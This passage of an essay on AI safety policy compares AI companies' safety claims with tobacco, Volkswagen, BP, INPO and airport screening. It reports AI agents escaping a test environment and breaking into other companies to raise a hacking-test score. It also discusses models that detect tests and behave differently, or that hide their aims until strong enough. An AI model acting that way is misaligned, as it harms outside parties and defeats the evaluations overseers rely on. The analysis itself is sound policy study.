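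Lobbying records would be better evidence than essays of whether an AI company believes its own warnings. A company risks little by asking for rules while Congress passes none, and VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first call in September. A company that fears its technology should support a strict bill even when it is likely to pass. Dobbe accused OpenAI in 2023 of asking for regulation in public while quietly lobbying against it. Internal messages would be even better evidence, because the warnings would look like marketing if executives privately called the danger exaggerated.

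### Exposure after the damage

Cosmetic safety work is more dangerous in AI than in older industries because the first great harm from AI could be permanent. It took four decades for the public to learn what tobacco companies knew about smoking. Millions of people had died by then, but governments could still restrict cigarettes and smokers could still quit. If AI caused permanent harm, for example because people could not regain control of it, exposing the company responsible would come too late to help.

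One reason for hope is that smaller failures may come first and serve as warnings. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a hacking test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited this break-in and similar ones by Anthropic's models as a reason for mandatory rules. Three Mile Island was such a warning. It did little or no measurable harm to public health, yet the nuclear industry founded INPO within nine months.

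People get more warning of a catastrophe when a larger share of failures are minor. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are ten minor failures of the same kind, in random order. The chance that the first failure is minor is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent. If people need three warnings before they act, the chance that all three come before the first catastrophe is (10 ÷ 11)³, or 75 percent.

The order in which small and large failures occur may not be random. A model that hid its aims until it was strong enough to succeed would avoid small failures, so its developers might get no warning. People may also respond too narrowly to the warnings they do get, as airport authorities did when they banned the items the last attacker had used.

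### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized emissions tests, but AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models since then have become more likely to classify a conversation as a test.

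AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which can affect the results. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the recognition of a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a Google DeepMind employee who works on AI safety: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

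Volkswagen knew that its emissions results were false, whereas an AI developer may not know how much a score improved because its model detected signs of a test. Light cigarettes are therefore a closer comparison, because their makers became more culpable as they learned how people actually smoked. Likewise, if a developer knows that its model detects signs of testing but publishes good scores without saying so, it is guilty of selective disclosure. Training the model to stop mentioning these signs could make things worse, because the model might still detect them.

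Engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and AI developers can similarly monitor models in ordinary use. But the cars polluted in everyday driving, while a dangerous model might behave well for months until it had an unusual opportunity. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude may have done in its break-ins.

### Employees who speak out

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more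 than 1,300 a week later.

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Those shares, which Mowshowitz quotes, are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

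It is hard to imagine tobacco scientists in the 1960s publishing such a letter with their chief executive's signature. But Amodei's signature is a reason not to treat the letter as dissent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and the signers asked the government to prepare for a possible slowdown but asked nothing of their own employers. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its writers deliberately left the dangers vague so that more people would sign.

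Some employees have gone further. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he was due to testify before New York's city council the following month. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that some staff want their companies to stop training new models altogether. Others may be less willing to speak since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. The three feared their firing would have this effect, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

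Employees spoke up in some of the earlier cases too, including Meta's researchers and the Google staff who petitioned against a member of its ethics council. Outspoken employees make the public more likely to learn about a problem early, but executives still decide what to do about it. Amodei has confirmed that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule, though it isn't clear how much its employees' worries contributed.

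### Precedents chosen because they became scandals

The argument from precedent also suffers from selection bias, a problem that isn't specific to AI. People remember tobacco, Volkswagen and "Beyond Petroleum" because they became scandals. A company that made a safety promise and kept it is unlikely to appear in a book about corporate deception. Famous cases therefore can't show what share of such promises turn out to be empty.

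Suppose 1,000 companies announce safety programmes, and 200 of the programmes are empty. Half of the empty ones become scandals. So do 2 percent of the sincere ones, because of accidents or unfair accusations.

| Invented example | Empty programmes | Sincere programmes | Share that are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Companies with a scandal | 100 | 16 | 86% |
| Companies without a scandal | 100 | 784 | 11% |

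Someone who studied only the scandals would conclude that 86 percent of safety programmes are empty, more than four times the true share. They would also learn nothing about the 100 empty programmes that nobody exposed. In reality, nobody knows how many empty programmes go unexposed, so the true share could also be high.

The same bias can mislead people about causes. Suppose 80 of the 100 exposed empty programmes and 640 of the 800 sincere ones were at companies with weak outside oversight. The proportion would be 80 percent in both groups, so weak oversight would not help tell them apart. But to someone who looked only at the exposed programmes, weak oversight could seem to explain the deception.

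Studies that start with a whole group of companies mostly avoid this problem, and their results vary widely. Companies never used about half of the incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied, while the typical report in Kim and Lyon's study of utilities overstated emissions cuts only slightly. The share of empty promises evidently depends heavily on the kind of promise, so neither result is a good guide to AI. Research on INPO has the opposite bias, because people chose to study an organization that seems to have worked.

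A single well-documented scandal can still show how a deception works and that a respected company was capable of it.

### Which precedent fits which safety claim

AI companies make several kinds of safety claim, and no single precedent fits them all. The following ranking puts the closest fit first and is a judgment about how well each comparison holds up against the six differences.

| Rank | Claim by an AI company | Closest precedent | Main weakness of the comparison |
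|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Our safeguards will stop misuse or sabotage | Airport checkpoints | A capable model may find weaknesses that no human attacker would |
| 2 | Our model passed its safety tests | Light cigarettes | A cigarette can't suspect a test |
| 3 | Our research found no serious harm | Meta's research on teenagers | Some AI companies publish unflattering findings |
| 4 | We will slow down if the danger grows | BP's promised move away from oil | Oil production is easier to measure than danger from AI |
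| 5 | Our industry can police itself | Responsible Care | Chemical companies had to report emissions and accidents by law |
| 6 | Fears about our product are unproven | Tobacco companies' campaign of doubt | Leading AI companies say their product is dangerous |

Airport checkpoints are the best comparison because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on a measure of total risk. Testers only have to count how many fake attacks get through. The tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the harms of smoking is the weakest comparison, although critics of AI companies often cite it. It would become much better if an AI company started to deny dangers that its own staff had documented.

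It is less clear whether the comparison breaks down for outside evaluation. Karpf compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. He expects evaluators who earn much less than the company employees they work beside to apply for jobs at the company eventually, unless the government backs them. INPO seems to have worked despite its close ties to the companies it inspected, but it had the backing of a federal regulator.
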